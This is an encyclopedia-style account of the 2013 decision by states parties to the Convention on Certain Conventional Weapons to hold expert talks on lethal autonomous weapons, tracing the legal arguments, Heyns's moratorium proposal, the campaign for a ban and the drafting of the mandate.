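# The November 2013 CCW decision to open international talks on lethal autonomous weapons

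## The convention and the weapons in question

On 15 November 2013 the 117 states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), meeting in Geneva, agreed to hold talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Just Security's *Major New Step Forward For International Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2013), written the same day, called the talks the first intergovernmental meeting on the subject. They would take place as an informal meeting of experts from 13 to 16 May 2014. The states made no commitment to negotiate rules for these weapons.

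### How the CCW works

Fifty-one states negotiated the CCW in 1980 to ban or restrict particular weapons that cause soldiers needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. It is a framework treaty, with general provisions in the main text, such as how states join or amend it, and the rules about weapons in five separate protocols. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Protocol I prohibits weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, Protocol II restricts mines and booby traps, Protocol III protects civilians from incendiary weapons, Protocol IV prohibits blinding lasers, and Protocol V deals with unexploded munitions left after a war.

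Any state party may propose a new protocol at any time, but all the states parties must agree to add it. The Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance* (2017) explains that a protocol binds only the states that ratify it. One government can therefore stop the others from adopting a protocol that it could have declined to ratify.

The states parties also make smaller decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They meet every year, with a larger Review Conference every five years. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reported that in November 2024 Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted its observers, and the annual session had to go ahead in informal mode. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament group that published her account,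 complains that the CCW treats consensus as a veto.

In outline, a new subject moves towards a protocol in four steps. States first discuss it informally, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a formal body with a mandate. If nobody objects, they then give the group a mandate to negotiate, and finally they adopt the protocol. A mandate is the agreed text that sets what a CCW meeting may do, for how long and with what result. The 2013 decision was the first step. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, proposed a timetable for the rest: a formal group working through 2016, a negotiating mandate that December, and a protocol one or two years later. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition campaigning for a ban, was still asking for the negotiating mandate.

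In December 2001 a Review Conference set up an expert group on explosive remnants of war, the shells and bombs that fail to explode. A year later the states parties instructed the group "to negotiate an instrument" (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, *Procedural Report of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2003), and they adopted Protocol V on 28 November 2003. The Review Conference had also told the group to study mines other than anti-personnel mines, chiefly those aimed at vehicles. China and Russia objected to negotiating limits on them, and the subject never got past discussion. It was still on the provisional agenda for the November 2013 meeting (United Nations, 2013).

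### A mixed record

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons point most often to Protocol IV, on blinding lasers. Louise Doswald-Beck, then a senior lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recounted its history in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). When Sweden and Switzerland first tried to have anti-personnel lasers declared illegal, in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on the lasers' medical effects and the law. A CCW expert group discussed the question while preparing for the 1995 Review Conference, whose main purpose was to tighten the rules on landmines. The conference could consider a new protocol only because Sweden had pressed persistently for that option.

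By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on blinding lasers and only the United States opposed one. Because decisions required consensus, that objection could have blocked the protocol. Over the following months, a Chinese company offered a portable laser for sale, advertising in a leaflet that it could injure an enemy's eyes, and a rifle-mounted American laser came close to production. Human Rights Watch published an investigation of the US programmes, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened, the Pentagon reversed its policy. The states parties adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995.

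The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It does not ban their production, because four states argued that a production ban would need verification and that there was no time to negotiate one. When the protocol came into force in July 1998, the ICRC said it was the first time since 1868 that states had outlawed a weapon before its deployment on the battlefield (statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, 1998). But according to Human Rights Watch, the United States had already sent two laser systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War, though its forces did not use them.

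The case of blinding lasers may not carry over fully to autonomous weapons. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2015) combined her own historical study with one by Sean Watts to list twelve conditions that favour a weapons ban. Blinding lasers met many of them. The ban was narrow, governments knew exactly what they were giving up, and they kept other lasers that could do a similar military job. For autonomous weapons, she found only one condition that clearly helped, the engagement of civil society. *Precedent for Preemption* concedes that autonomous weapons are a broader class with far more military potential, and argues that this makes a ban more pressing. That may well be true, but it concerns the need for a ban rather than Crootof's question of whether states would accept one.

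The CCW was less successful with landmines and cluster munitions. The 1995 conference that banned blinding lasers failed to finish its main task, amending the landmine protocol. The states parties amended it in May 1996, but they regulated anti-personnel mines without banning them. A separate treaty banned them in 1997. In February 2007, Norway led a group of frustrated CCW members who again went outside the convention, and by May 2008 they had a treaty against cluster munitions. Just Security attributed both moves largely to the CCW's slowness and failure to reach consensus.

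A treaty negotiated outside the CCW can leave out states that would accept rules within it. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States all accepted the CCW's weaker rules on mines but refused to join the mine ban, the Arms Control Association notes. For autonomous weapons, the CCW was attractive in 2013 because the states most advanced in the technology were already members, although each of them could also block an agreement.

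### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The November 2013 decision did not define lethal autonomous weapons, but two bodies with very different aims had arrived at nearly the same working definition in the same week of November 2012. Under Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more human input. The Directive's glossary defines selecting a target as determining that a particular target or group of targets is to be engaged. *Losing Humanity* (2012), the report in which Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called for a pre-emptive ban, describes "fully autonomous weapons" in nearly the same words. Christof Heyns (2013) adopted the shared wording in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial,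 summary or arbitrary executions*, which proposed a moratorium to the UN Human Rights Council. Similar wording remains in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the provisional draft of the CCW's present expert group, which refers to a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target".

People in this debate also classify weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched the loop terms to the Pentagon's terms.

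| *Losing Humanity* | The Directive | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon system | Selects the target, as with the armed drones of 2013 |
| Human on the loop | Human-supervised autonomous weapon system | Watches, and can step in to stop an attack |
| Human out of the loop | Autonomous weapon system (a term that also covers supervised systems) | Activates the weapon and takes no further part |

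The category in the middle row is unstable because a supervisor may have the power to override a weapon but be unable to use it. Heyns pointed out that a machine may decide in nanoseconds, using information its supervisor cannot see. He counted such weapons as out of the loop, and so did Human Rights Watch.

Autonomous machines also differ from automatic ones. An automatic system, such as the household appliance Heyns gives as an example, runs a fixed routine in a structured, predictable setting. An autonomous system works in an open and changing environment, so its behaviour may be impossible to predict, especially when it meets other autonomous systems. Heyns added that calling a machine autonomous does not imply that it has anything like free will or moral agency.

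### What the Pentagon required

The Directive was the first public policy of any country on such weapons. Its central demand is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three kinds of system could go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process:

- semi-autonomous weapons, with lethal force allowed;
- human-supervised autonomous weapons, for defending manned bases and vehicles, ships or aircraft against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided that the weapons did not select humans as targets;
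- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, to equipment.

Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve anything else, once before formal development and again before fielding. They had to be satisfied with its testing, safeguards and legality. The Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive all these requirements except the legal review in cases of "urgent military operational need."

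Commentators disagreed about whether the Directive required a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch thought it did, calling it "in effect a moratorium" with waivers, and repeated the point in a statement on the eve of the CCW decision. Stop Killer Robots' *New US policy* went further, saying that a human must "always" be in the loop, though it too mentioned the waiver. Mark Gubrud's *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), written within a week of the Directive's release, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the Directive presumed the United States would develop and use autonomous weapons under certain guidelines. Gubrud was writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a scientists' group that itself wanted a ban, so the disagreement was not between supporters and opponents of a ban.

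The Directive's text supports Gubrud's reading. It never uses the phrase "in the loop", and it allowed supervised defensive weapons to fire with a human merely on the loop and without special permission. It also does not explain what an "appropriate" level of judgment is. Human Rights Watch itself noticed this, and asked whether one operator overseeing a dozen weapons would qualify. Human Rights Watch's reading does describe the practical default, since a weapon that selected and killed people without supervision could not proceed unless three very senior officials approved it twice. In January 2023 the Pentagon replaced the Directive with a version that Human Rights Watch (2023) judged not to be radically different.

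### Did such weapons already exist?

Heyns wrote in April 2013 that nobody had yet deployed robots with "full lethal autonomy". He then listed systems already in use or in development, several of which are hard to reconcile with that claim.

The US Navy's Phalanx automatically detects, tracks and engages anti-ship missiles and aircraft. The Counter Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system (C-RAM) does something similar on land against incoming shells and rockets. Once switched on, both select and engage targets, so they meet the plain wording of the definition of autonomous weapons and fit well in the Directive's supervised class. Human Rights Watch classed them as automatic rather than autonomous because they sense an incoming munition and respond in a pre-programmed way. That reasoning is persuasive for C-RAM but less so for Phalanx, which also engages aircraft, and these are not munitions and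 usually have people in them.

South Korea's sentry robots, built by Samsung Techwin and deployed in the demilitarized zone, detect people with infrared sensors. Human operators controlled them in 2013, but the robots also had an "automatic mode". Heyns did not describe what that mode allowed. If the robots could fire in that mode, whether they were autonomous weapons depended on a setting that inspectors could not see from the outside.

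Israel's Harpy is the hardest case. Heyns described it as a "fire-and-forget" autonomous weapon that detects, attacks and destroys radar emitters. It searches for its target, so it does not fit Human Rights Watch's category of automatic defences, which respond to incoming threats. The Directive might class it as semi-autonomous, a category that includes fire-and-forget homing munitions if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only targets a human has already selected. A Harpy launched at a known radar site might meet that condition. If it is sent to attack whichever radar switches on, a human chooses the type of target but the machine chooses the particular one, and it is difficult to see how "select and engage" could exclude that. The shared definition is not limited to weapons that pick out people, which someone could argue are the real worry, and an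 attack on a radar could also kill its crew.

Campaigners nonetheless held that the weapons had not yet been developed. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), a memorandum to the delegates in Geneva that November, states that they "do not yet exist", and *Losing Humanity* had cited experts who expected them within 20 to 30 years. Two years later, Crootof argued that autonomous weapons were already in use and that nobody had agreed on what separated them from "fully" autonomous ones. Much of this disagreement is about the word "fully", but it mattered because a ban can be pre-emptive only if the weapon does not yet exist, and governments give up a hypothetical weapon more easily than one they already have.

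The question also came up in the drafting of the 2013 decision. The proposed text referred to "emerging technologies", and Mia Gandenberger (2013) reported in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* that Cuba wanted to delete the phrase. Israel, which makes Harpy, and the United States, which makes Phalanx, refused. China then suggested adding the word "existing", but the final text did not include it.

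## Two demands: Heyns's moratorium and the Campaign's ban

Before the CCW states met in November 2013, they had heard two proposals that went well beyond talks. Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, wanted every state to pause work on lethal autonomous robotics (LARs), his term for autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted a treaty banning them for good.

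A special rapporteur is an independent expert who reports to the UN Human Rights Council and can recommend action but not order it. Heyns's predecessor, Philip Alston, discussed robotic weapons in his final report to the General Assembly in 2010 and called for an expert group to consider whether they complied with human rights and humanitarian law. Heyns repeated that call and added a call for the moratorium in his report, UN document A/HRC/23/47, dated 9 April 2013.

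### Heyns's case

International humanitarian law (IHL) requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians (the rule of distinction) and forbids attacks that they expect to harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage (the rule of proportionality). Heyns doubted that robots could reliably follow either rule, because their sensors were inadequate and they could not understand context. Some legal categories were also hard to code, such as a soldier who is surrendering or a person out of uniform who is taking a direct part in hostilities. Proportionality seemed harder still, because lawyers explain it with phrases like "common sense" and "good faith".

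Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought robots might obey the law better than soldiers do. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check every attack before the weapon fired. According to *Losing Humanity*, the software first checks whether the law or the rules of engagement forbid the attack and whether the robot's orders require it. An algorithm then weighs the likely military effect against the likely damage to civilians. The robot may fire only if the attack meets every constraint and keeps that damage as low as military necessity allows. Arkin considered it too early to know whether this would work.

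Heyns took seriously the idea that robots might comply with the law better than people. He wrote that robots do not panic or take revenge, and that a robot can approach a suspicious stranger and hold its fire until the stranger shoots, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot at once. If robots did comply better, states might even have a duty to use them. He concluded that robots would probably meet the legal standard in some situations and fail it in others. For example, a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might meet it, but one that had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. That is a reason to limit where armies use such weapons, but not to ban them everywhere.

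Heyns was also concerned that nobody might be answerable for an unlawful killing. Because a robot has no moral agency, he considered whether programmers, manufacturers, commanders or political leaders could be held responsible. The law holds commanders responsible for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known of it and failed to act, but a commander may not understand a robot's programming well enough to meet that test. Suing the manufacturer would often mean bringing a case in a foreign country, which many victims could not afford. Heyns argued that if nobody could be held responsible, the use of the weapon should count as unlawful.

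He also suggested ways to avoid that outcome. States could assign responsibility before deploying a weapon, or split it among several people. They could also install recording devices and review the footage after every lethal use, which might make a robot's actions easier to scrutinise than a soldier's. These measures would help establish what happened and who had agreed to answer for it, but would not necessarily lead to a war crimes conviction. *Losing Humanity* points out that a programmer would be criminally liable only for causing the unlawful act intentionally, and agreeing in advance to take responsibility does not mean intending such an act.

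Heyns also feared that robots would make war more frequent. Governments hesitate to fight partly because their own soldiers will die, and a public that expects no losses may stop paying attention. He recorded the objection that this would count equally against drones, high-altitude bombing and anything else that spares soldiers. He answered that reducing a risk is different from removing it, and that a side facing no danger at all is engaged in "one-sided killing" more than in war. But he also expected robots to work alongside soldiers at first, so the side using them would still have people in danger. His argument that more frequent wars could kill more people in total, even if each war killed fewer, was stronger, though he did not estimate how large this effect might be.

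His last argument applies to enemy fighters as much as to civilians. Heyns asked whether it might be "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill" even if robots could comply with IHL and saved lives on average. The argument that it is wrong is that a human being should deliberate before taking a life and bear the moral burden, which a machine cannot do. Heyns cited the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that IHL implicitly requires a human to make the decision to use lethal force. On that view, any death that results from a machine's decision is arbitrary, however accurate the machine. Heyns added that soldiers sometimes show more mercy than the law requires, and that a robot built to meet the legal minimum would never do so.

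If robots really would save lives, refusing to use them would lead to more deaths. Heyns acknowledged the view that rejecting the technology altogether "could amount to not properly protecting life". Some of his legal support is also weak. He cited the 1907 Hague rule that combatants must "be commanded by a person", but that phrase continues "responsible for his subordinates" and was written as a condition for militias to count as lawful forces, not as a rule about choosing targets.

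### Why he asked for a pause

Only the argument about machines deciding to kill would justify a complete ban. Engineers could improve a robot's ability to distinguish civilians from combatants, and lawmakers could close the gap in responsibility, but a machine would still be making the decision. Heyns called this "an overriding consideration". If it is wrong for machines to make that decision, he wrote, nothing else can justify deploying them, no matter how competent they are.

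In the body of his report, Heyns said that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have the power of life and death over people. He was more guarded in his conclusions, where he referred only to "widespread concern" that killing by robots may denigrate the value of life. He also allowed that a state might demonstrate that "specific uses should in particular circumstances be permitted", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement.

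Heyns wanted a pause mostly because of timing. People know little about a technology's risks before it exists, and once it exists, vested interests may block efforts to control it. Governments able to build LARs said they did not currently envisage using them, but armies had also at first meant to use aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance. Robotic weapons develop in small steps and share much of their technology with civilian machines, so states might reach a dangerous point almost without noticing. A pause would let them decide what to do about LARs before that happened.

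Heyns therefore wanted the Human Rights Council to ask every state to adopt a national moratorium on LARs, lasting until there was an internationally agreed framework. Each moratorium would cover at least testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use. His list does not mention research, or development short of testing.

Heyns also asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a High Level Panel of experts from fields including law, robotics, military operations and philosophy. The panel was to report within a year on the state of the technology and whether existing law was adequate, and to propose a framework. This request was closer than the moratorium to what the CCW states agreed in November, although they chose to hold their own meeting and did not ask it to propose anything as specific as a framework. The CCW deals with armed conflict, but Heyns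 was also concerned about police and governments using robots against their own populations, where human rights law restricts killing more tightly than the law of war does.

### The Campaign and its demand

The idea of prohibiting these weapons predates the Campaign. In 2009 several experts founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) to call for international action, and in 2010 it proposed a norm against autonomous weapons at a meeting in Berlin. According to a November 2012 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Article 36 was the first non-governmental organisation to suggest an outright ban, in April 2012.

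That October, representatives of seven organisations met in New York and agreed to form a joint campaign. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* lists the organisations as ICRAC, Article 36, Human Rights Watch, IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic published *Losing Humanity* on 19 November.

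*Losing Humanity* makes many of the arguments that Heyns later took up, but with more certainty. Heyns thought robots might sometimes comply with IHL, whereas Human Rights Watch and the clinic held that fully autonomous weapons would be incapable of it. They gave the example of a frightened mother running towards a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. A soldier could recognise her fear and hold fire, but a robot might register one person charging and two people with guns. The example rests on a claim they took from the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, that a system without emotions cannot predict people's emotions. That seems doubtful, because a system might learn to recognise signs of fear without feeling it.

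They also relied on the Martens Clause, a rule from 1899 under which people remain protected by the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. As evidence of public conscience, they cited a survey Arkin had helped run, in which more than half the participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a life. Arkin cautioned that the sample made the results more descriptive than quantitative.

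The Campaign launched in London on 23 April 2013. The same day, Robohub's *Stopping the deployment of “killer robots”* (2013) quoted its demand for a "pre-emptive and comprehensive ban" on fully autonomous weapons, which would stop states from developing and producing them as well as from using them. By the end of its first year, the Campaign had 48 member organisations in 23 countries.

In a synopsis of 21 May, *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots urged all countries to adopt Heyns's recommendations, including the moratorium. The Campaign also overstated his position by saying he had found that new international law was "urgently needed". He had written that if the law had to be reinforced, states must do it while they still could.

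| | Heyns's moratorium | The Campaign's ban |
|---|---|---|
| Activities covered | At least testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use | Development, production and use |
| Legal form | A national measure in each state | A binding international treaty |
| Duration | Until states agree on a framework | Permanent |
| Burden of proof | On those who want to deploy a weapon, for each use | No proof of good performance would lift the ban |

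Heyns listed more activities, but the Campaign included "development", which covers work that a company might do years before it has anything to test. The moratorium had no end date and would continue until states agreed, so it could last indefinitely, though each government would control its own moratorium and could lift it.

Heyns's burden of proof is difficult to reconcile with his moratorium. He wanted "considerable proof" from anyone who wished to deploy these weapons, but he also wanted states to stop testing them, and it is hard to see where else the proof would come from. The American law professors Anderson and Waxman made a similar point against the ban. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, they argued that it would mean giving up forms of automation that might make attacks more precise and less harmful to civilians. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they called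 it "especially pernicious" to ban research and development before anyone knew what benefits might follow.

### Does existing law suffice?

*Losing Humanity* quotes Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, on the difficulty of applying the rule of proportionality, but he soon became one of the report's main critics. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013) accused Human Rights Watch of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. Biological weapons, for example, are unlawful even against soldiers, while a rifle is a lawful weapon that someone can use unlawfully to murder a civilian.

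His main example was the Scud missile, which Iraq fired in the 1990–91 Gulf War. Scuds were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at military targets inside cities, but an army could lawfully fire them at troops in open desert. Schmitt argued that a robot that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may likewise be lawful if commanders use it only where there are no civilians, for instance against tanks in a remote desert, or from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes. It would be unlawful in itself only if its intended use included no circumstances in which it could strike lawful targets without endangering civilians indiscriminately. A robot designed to attack people in cities would therefore have to be able to tell soldiers from civilians. Schmitt added that if no autonomous weapon could ever comply with IHL, as Human Rights Watch believed, such weapons would already be illegal without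 a new treaty.

He also thought Human Rights Watch expected more of robots than of people. In 1988 the computers on the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, correctly showed that an Iranian airliner was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack and shot it down, killing 290 people.

Schmitt seems right about the law as it stood. The desert example refutes the claim that every fully autonomous weapon must violate the rule of distinction. But states can ban a weapon that has some lawful uses, as many did with anti-personnel mines in 1997, if they expect armies to misuse it or think the harm too great. Schmitt himself admits that the unlawful use of lawful weapons is "far from rare", which gives them some reason to worry. IHL also forbids an attack when there is enough doubt about a target to make a reasonable attacker hesitate, and he concedes that a standard based on human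 reasonableness is hard to turn into an algorithm.

Anderson and Waxman agreed that the existing law of war could govern autonomous weapons, but they wanted governments to scrutinise these weapons in the legal reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. (The campaigning group Article 36 is named after this provision.) They also wanted governments to share their practices, and common standards to develop along with the technology. The weakness of this approach is that each state reviews its own weapons and, as Heyns noted, need not disclose the result. Anderson and Waxman predicted that someone would build and sell a weapon that fires at anyone who is shooting, without regard for civilians nearby. They thought such weapons would be much easier to make than lawful ones. A state willing to build one might ignore a treaty, but it could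 ignore a voluntary standard even more easily.

Heyns left the question of whether existing law was enough to his proposed panel, though he reported wide acceptance that states needed some control beyond the general rules. Lawyers still disagree on the question. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues, much as Schmitt did, that critics misunderstand the rule of distinction, and adds that they define autonomous weapons too broadly.

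Some opponents of the weapons have since moved away from the claim that robots cannot tell civilians from combatants. Rosert and Sauer warn in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that this claim makes the weapons acceptable once people believe they can make the distinction. They would base the case for a prohibition primarily on human dignity, the argument that Heyns called overriding. Human Rights Watch has also given that kind of argument more prominence. Its August 2018 report with the Harvard clinic was about the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, according to its *Reviewing the Record* (2019).

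### The precedent of blinding lasers

Schmitt thought a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had "even left the drawing board". Supporters of a ban could answer that the CCW states had prohibited blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. That precedent shows that states can agree to ban a weapon early, but it is less helpful on how to define the weapon.

Unlike a blinding laser, which is a particular device that causes a recognisable injury, autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many different weapons, and a missile leaves the same wreckage whether a person or a computer chose the target. Anderson and Waxman described how a small armed robot that scouts ahead of infantry might become autonomous in stages, though it might look the same throughout. At first it alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. In a later version the robot fires unless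 the operator vetoes the attack. Later still, it asks permission only when the expected harm to civilians exceeds a certain level. If an enemy jams the radio link, the army has a reason to let the robot operate without it.

*Losing Humanity* partly anticipated this problem by proposing a ban that would also cover weapons whose supervisors could not realistically intervene. That closes a loophole, but a weapon's legality would then depend on the operator's workload and reaction time, which other states could hardly check. Human Rights Watch and the clinic acknowledged that deciding where to draw the line would take "further study".

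The laser protocol offers a partial model because it bans only lasers designed to blind, and armies kept the ones they use to measure distances and guide bombs. States could similarly regulate autonomous weapons by purpose, banning systems designed to select people as targets while allowing missile defences. They could also require human control over attacks with any weapon, so they would not need to list forbidden machines.

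Either rule would be narrower than the comprehensive ban the Campaign asked for in London. The laser protocol was also narrower, since it left out production, partly because of worries about verification. The Campaign also wanted to prohibit development and production, for weapons that would be harder to identify than a laser.

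## What the states parties agreed, phrase by phrase

Governments first debated autonomous weapons together on 30 May 2013, when Heyns presented his report calling for a moratorium to the Human Rights Council in Geneva. Less than six months later, the subject had moved to a disarmament body, the CCW, whose states parties agreed to a more modest proposal to hold talks.

### From the Human Rights Council to the CCW

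Twenty states spoke about the weapons in the Council, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013), and none opposed discussing them further. Pakistan, which went furthest, wanted the weapons prohibited because nobody would be able to restrict them once they existed, according to the official summary from UN Geneva (2013). Sierra Leone endorsed Heyns's moratorium. Cuba's delegate did too, according to *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* by the Campaign's coordinator, Wareham (2013), although Cuba's written statement had not mentioned it.

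Britain alone rejected both a ban and a moratorium, because it considered existing international law sufficient. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* described Britain as isolated even from the United States, France and Germany. This makes the allies sound keener than they were, since the French and German statements did not mention the moratorium. The recommendations Germany picked out as worth considering were to obey international law, be open about how states evaluate new weapons, and join an international debate.

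Governments disagreed more openly about where to hold that debate. The European Union, Austria, Britain and the United States thought the Human Rights Council was the wrong place. France proposed the CCW, saying it had the necessary legal, technical and military expertise and could involve the countries needed to make any new rules universal. France also questioned whether Heyns's expert panel was needed. Brazil supported the panel, but also suggested the CCW as a possible forum for a future regime on the weapons.

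France was well placed to get its way. It told the Council that it neither had nor intended to acquire robotic weapons able to fire independently, and its disarmament ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, was due to chair the CCW's November meeting. By October, French diplomats were consulting other states on a mandate. They said so at a New York event described in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigning at the UN in New York*. Speaking in New York a day later, Heyns said that no single forum could deal with the whole topic.

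Sixteen states raised the issue of these weapons that month in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *More states speak out at UN* (2013) collected their statements. Costa Rica asked states to consider national moratoria and to discuss an eventual prohibition, Egypt wanted regulations before anyone developed or deployed the weapons, and Pakistan wanted international regulation. Others asked only for talks. Japan suggested starting with basic elements such as a definition. Britain, which had opposed a ban in May, now said that the subject was "well within the expert remit of the CCW".

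The United States made the most careful statement. It supported an "informal, exploratory discussion" in the CCW and had earlier said that it welcomed discussion "if the mandate is right". It favoured the CCW partly because the members included states that had built autonomous functions into their weapons or were considering it. Australia's statement of 14 November used almost the same phrase, "informal exploratory discussion", and listed the weapons' military utility among the things to explore (Australian Mission in Geneva, 2013).

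Simon-Michel presented his draft mandate on Monday 11 November, at informal consultations before the annual meeting. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, eighteen states responded, almost all in favour and none against. The states parties adopted the final version at 4:47 that Friday afternoon, as part of the meeting's report.

### The text and the changes states wanted

The agreement is in two paragraphs of that report, which Just Security reproduced the same day. In paragraph 18, the states parties welcomed a proposal to look into "questions related to emerging technologies" in the field of LAWS. In paragraph 32, which is the mandate, they directed the chairperson to convene "a four-day informal Meeting of Experts" in May 2014 to discuss those questions "in the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention". He would submit a report to the states' next annual meeting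 "under his own responsibility, ... objectively reflecting the discussions held".

Gandenberger recorded the changes that governments sought during the week. The scientists' group ICRAC submitted its own list in writing, and Human Rights Watch asked for more time.

| Change sought | Who wanted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add "in the context of the objectives and purposes" of the CCW | India | Accepted |
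| Delete "emerging technologies" | Cuba | Israel and the United States refused |
| Add "existing" alongside "emerging" | China | Not accepted |
| Move the dates | China, Russia and Belarus | Not accepted |
| Meet for five days instead of three | ICRAC and Human Rights Watch | Extended to four |
| Cover weapons that are not lethal | ICRAC | Not accepted |
| Set up a Group of Governmental Experts | ICRAC | Not accepted |

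ICRAC wanted a formal group because it would show that states took the matter seriously. Two years later, Human Rights Watch (2015) was still asking for one, and pointed out that its key documents would be translated into the UN's official languages, which helps smaller delegations take part. But even a formal group can negotiate a treaty only with a mandate to do so, as the CCW's fruitless work on anti-vehicle mines had shown, so the talks' informal status was not the main obstacle to a treaty.

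The verb "discuss" excluded negotiation. Delegates could argue for a ban in May, but the meeting had no power to adopt one or start drafting it. The states parties also did not agree that the weapons were a problem or that the law had a gap. Human Rights Watch (2013) announced on 15 November that governments had recognised "that urgent action is needed". Some governments had said so in speeches, but the agreed text does not include this statement.

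The mandate left open which questions the talks would cover. Human Rights Watch thought it broad enough to include legal, technical, ethical and humanitarian questions and the spread of the weapons to other countries. Simon-Michel said he had made it broad deliberately, because states were only beginning to define the problem.

### "Emerging technologies"

This was the phrase governments fought over. Gandenberger did not report the reasons Cuba, Israel and the United States gave, but their other statements suggest some. In the Human Rights Council, Cuba had spoken at length about drones and asked for an investigation of how many people they had killed. The Arms Control Association's *More Scrutiny for Autonomous Weapons* (2014) reports that, a year after the decision, Cuban and Palestinian delegates suggested that American and Israeli drones already counted as autonomous or semi-autonomous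 weapons. Deleting "emerging technologies" would have made it easier to bring those drones into the talks. China's proposal would probably have had the same effect while keeping the words Israel and the United States wanted.

Israel and the United States, the two countries that refused, had weapons in service that others might have wanted to discuss. In May the United States had told the Human Rights Council that the issue was not new, since armies had for decades used certain missiles that could operate autonomously. In November it described the subject as "future systems that operate without human intervention". Both statements could be true if the old missiles were not autonomous in the relevant sense, but the second kept attention away from them. The two countries most likely refused because they did not want an international meeting to examine their existing arsenals. They may also have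 wanted, like most other states, to keep a dispute about drone strikes out of the meeting.

ICRAC warned that the phrase might discourage states from considering existing "precursor" systems. Richard Moyes of Article 36 had already argued in New York that states should look at such systems to work out how much human control is enough. The mandate did not forbid this, and a delegate could raise a missile defence system as a comparison, since what armies already accept is relevant to what they might accept next. But a state that did not want to answer could say that the subject was future technology. Britain said in 2014 that "we are not speaking here about existing weapons systems".

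The phrase could also support an argument against any rules. Russia's delegate said in 2014 that there were no working models of lethal autonomous weapons, and doubted that states could usefully regulate "virtual technology". Campaigners had a similar difficulty because they were seeking rules for weapons that they too said did not yet exist.

The states parties reused this wording in 2016, when they decided to create a formal expert group on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) still uses the phrase in the group's name.

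### "Lethal" and the purposes of the convention

The word "lethal" came from Heyns's report. It suited his office, which dealt with unlawful killing, better than it suited arms control. ICRAC argued for dropping the word because autonomous weapons meant only to injure or subdue people could still cause unnecessary suffering, and weapons that attacked only equipment could be destabilising if rival systems reacted to each other in unexpected ways. The second reason is stronger, because a machine could start a war by destroying a radar or a warship's sensors without killing anyone. The states parties did not define "lethal", so it was unclear whether the mandate covered a weapon like Israel's Harpy, which attacks radars that may have crews.

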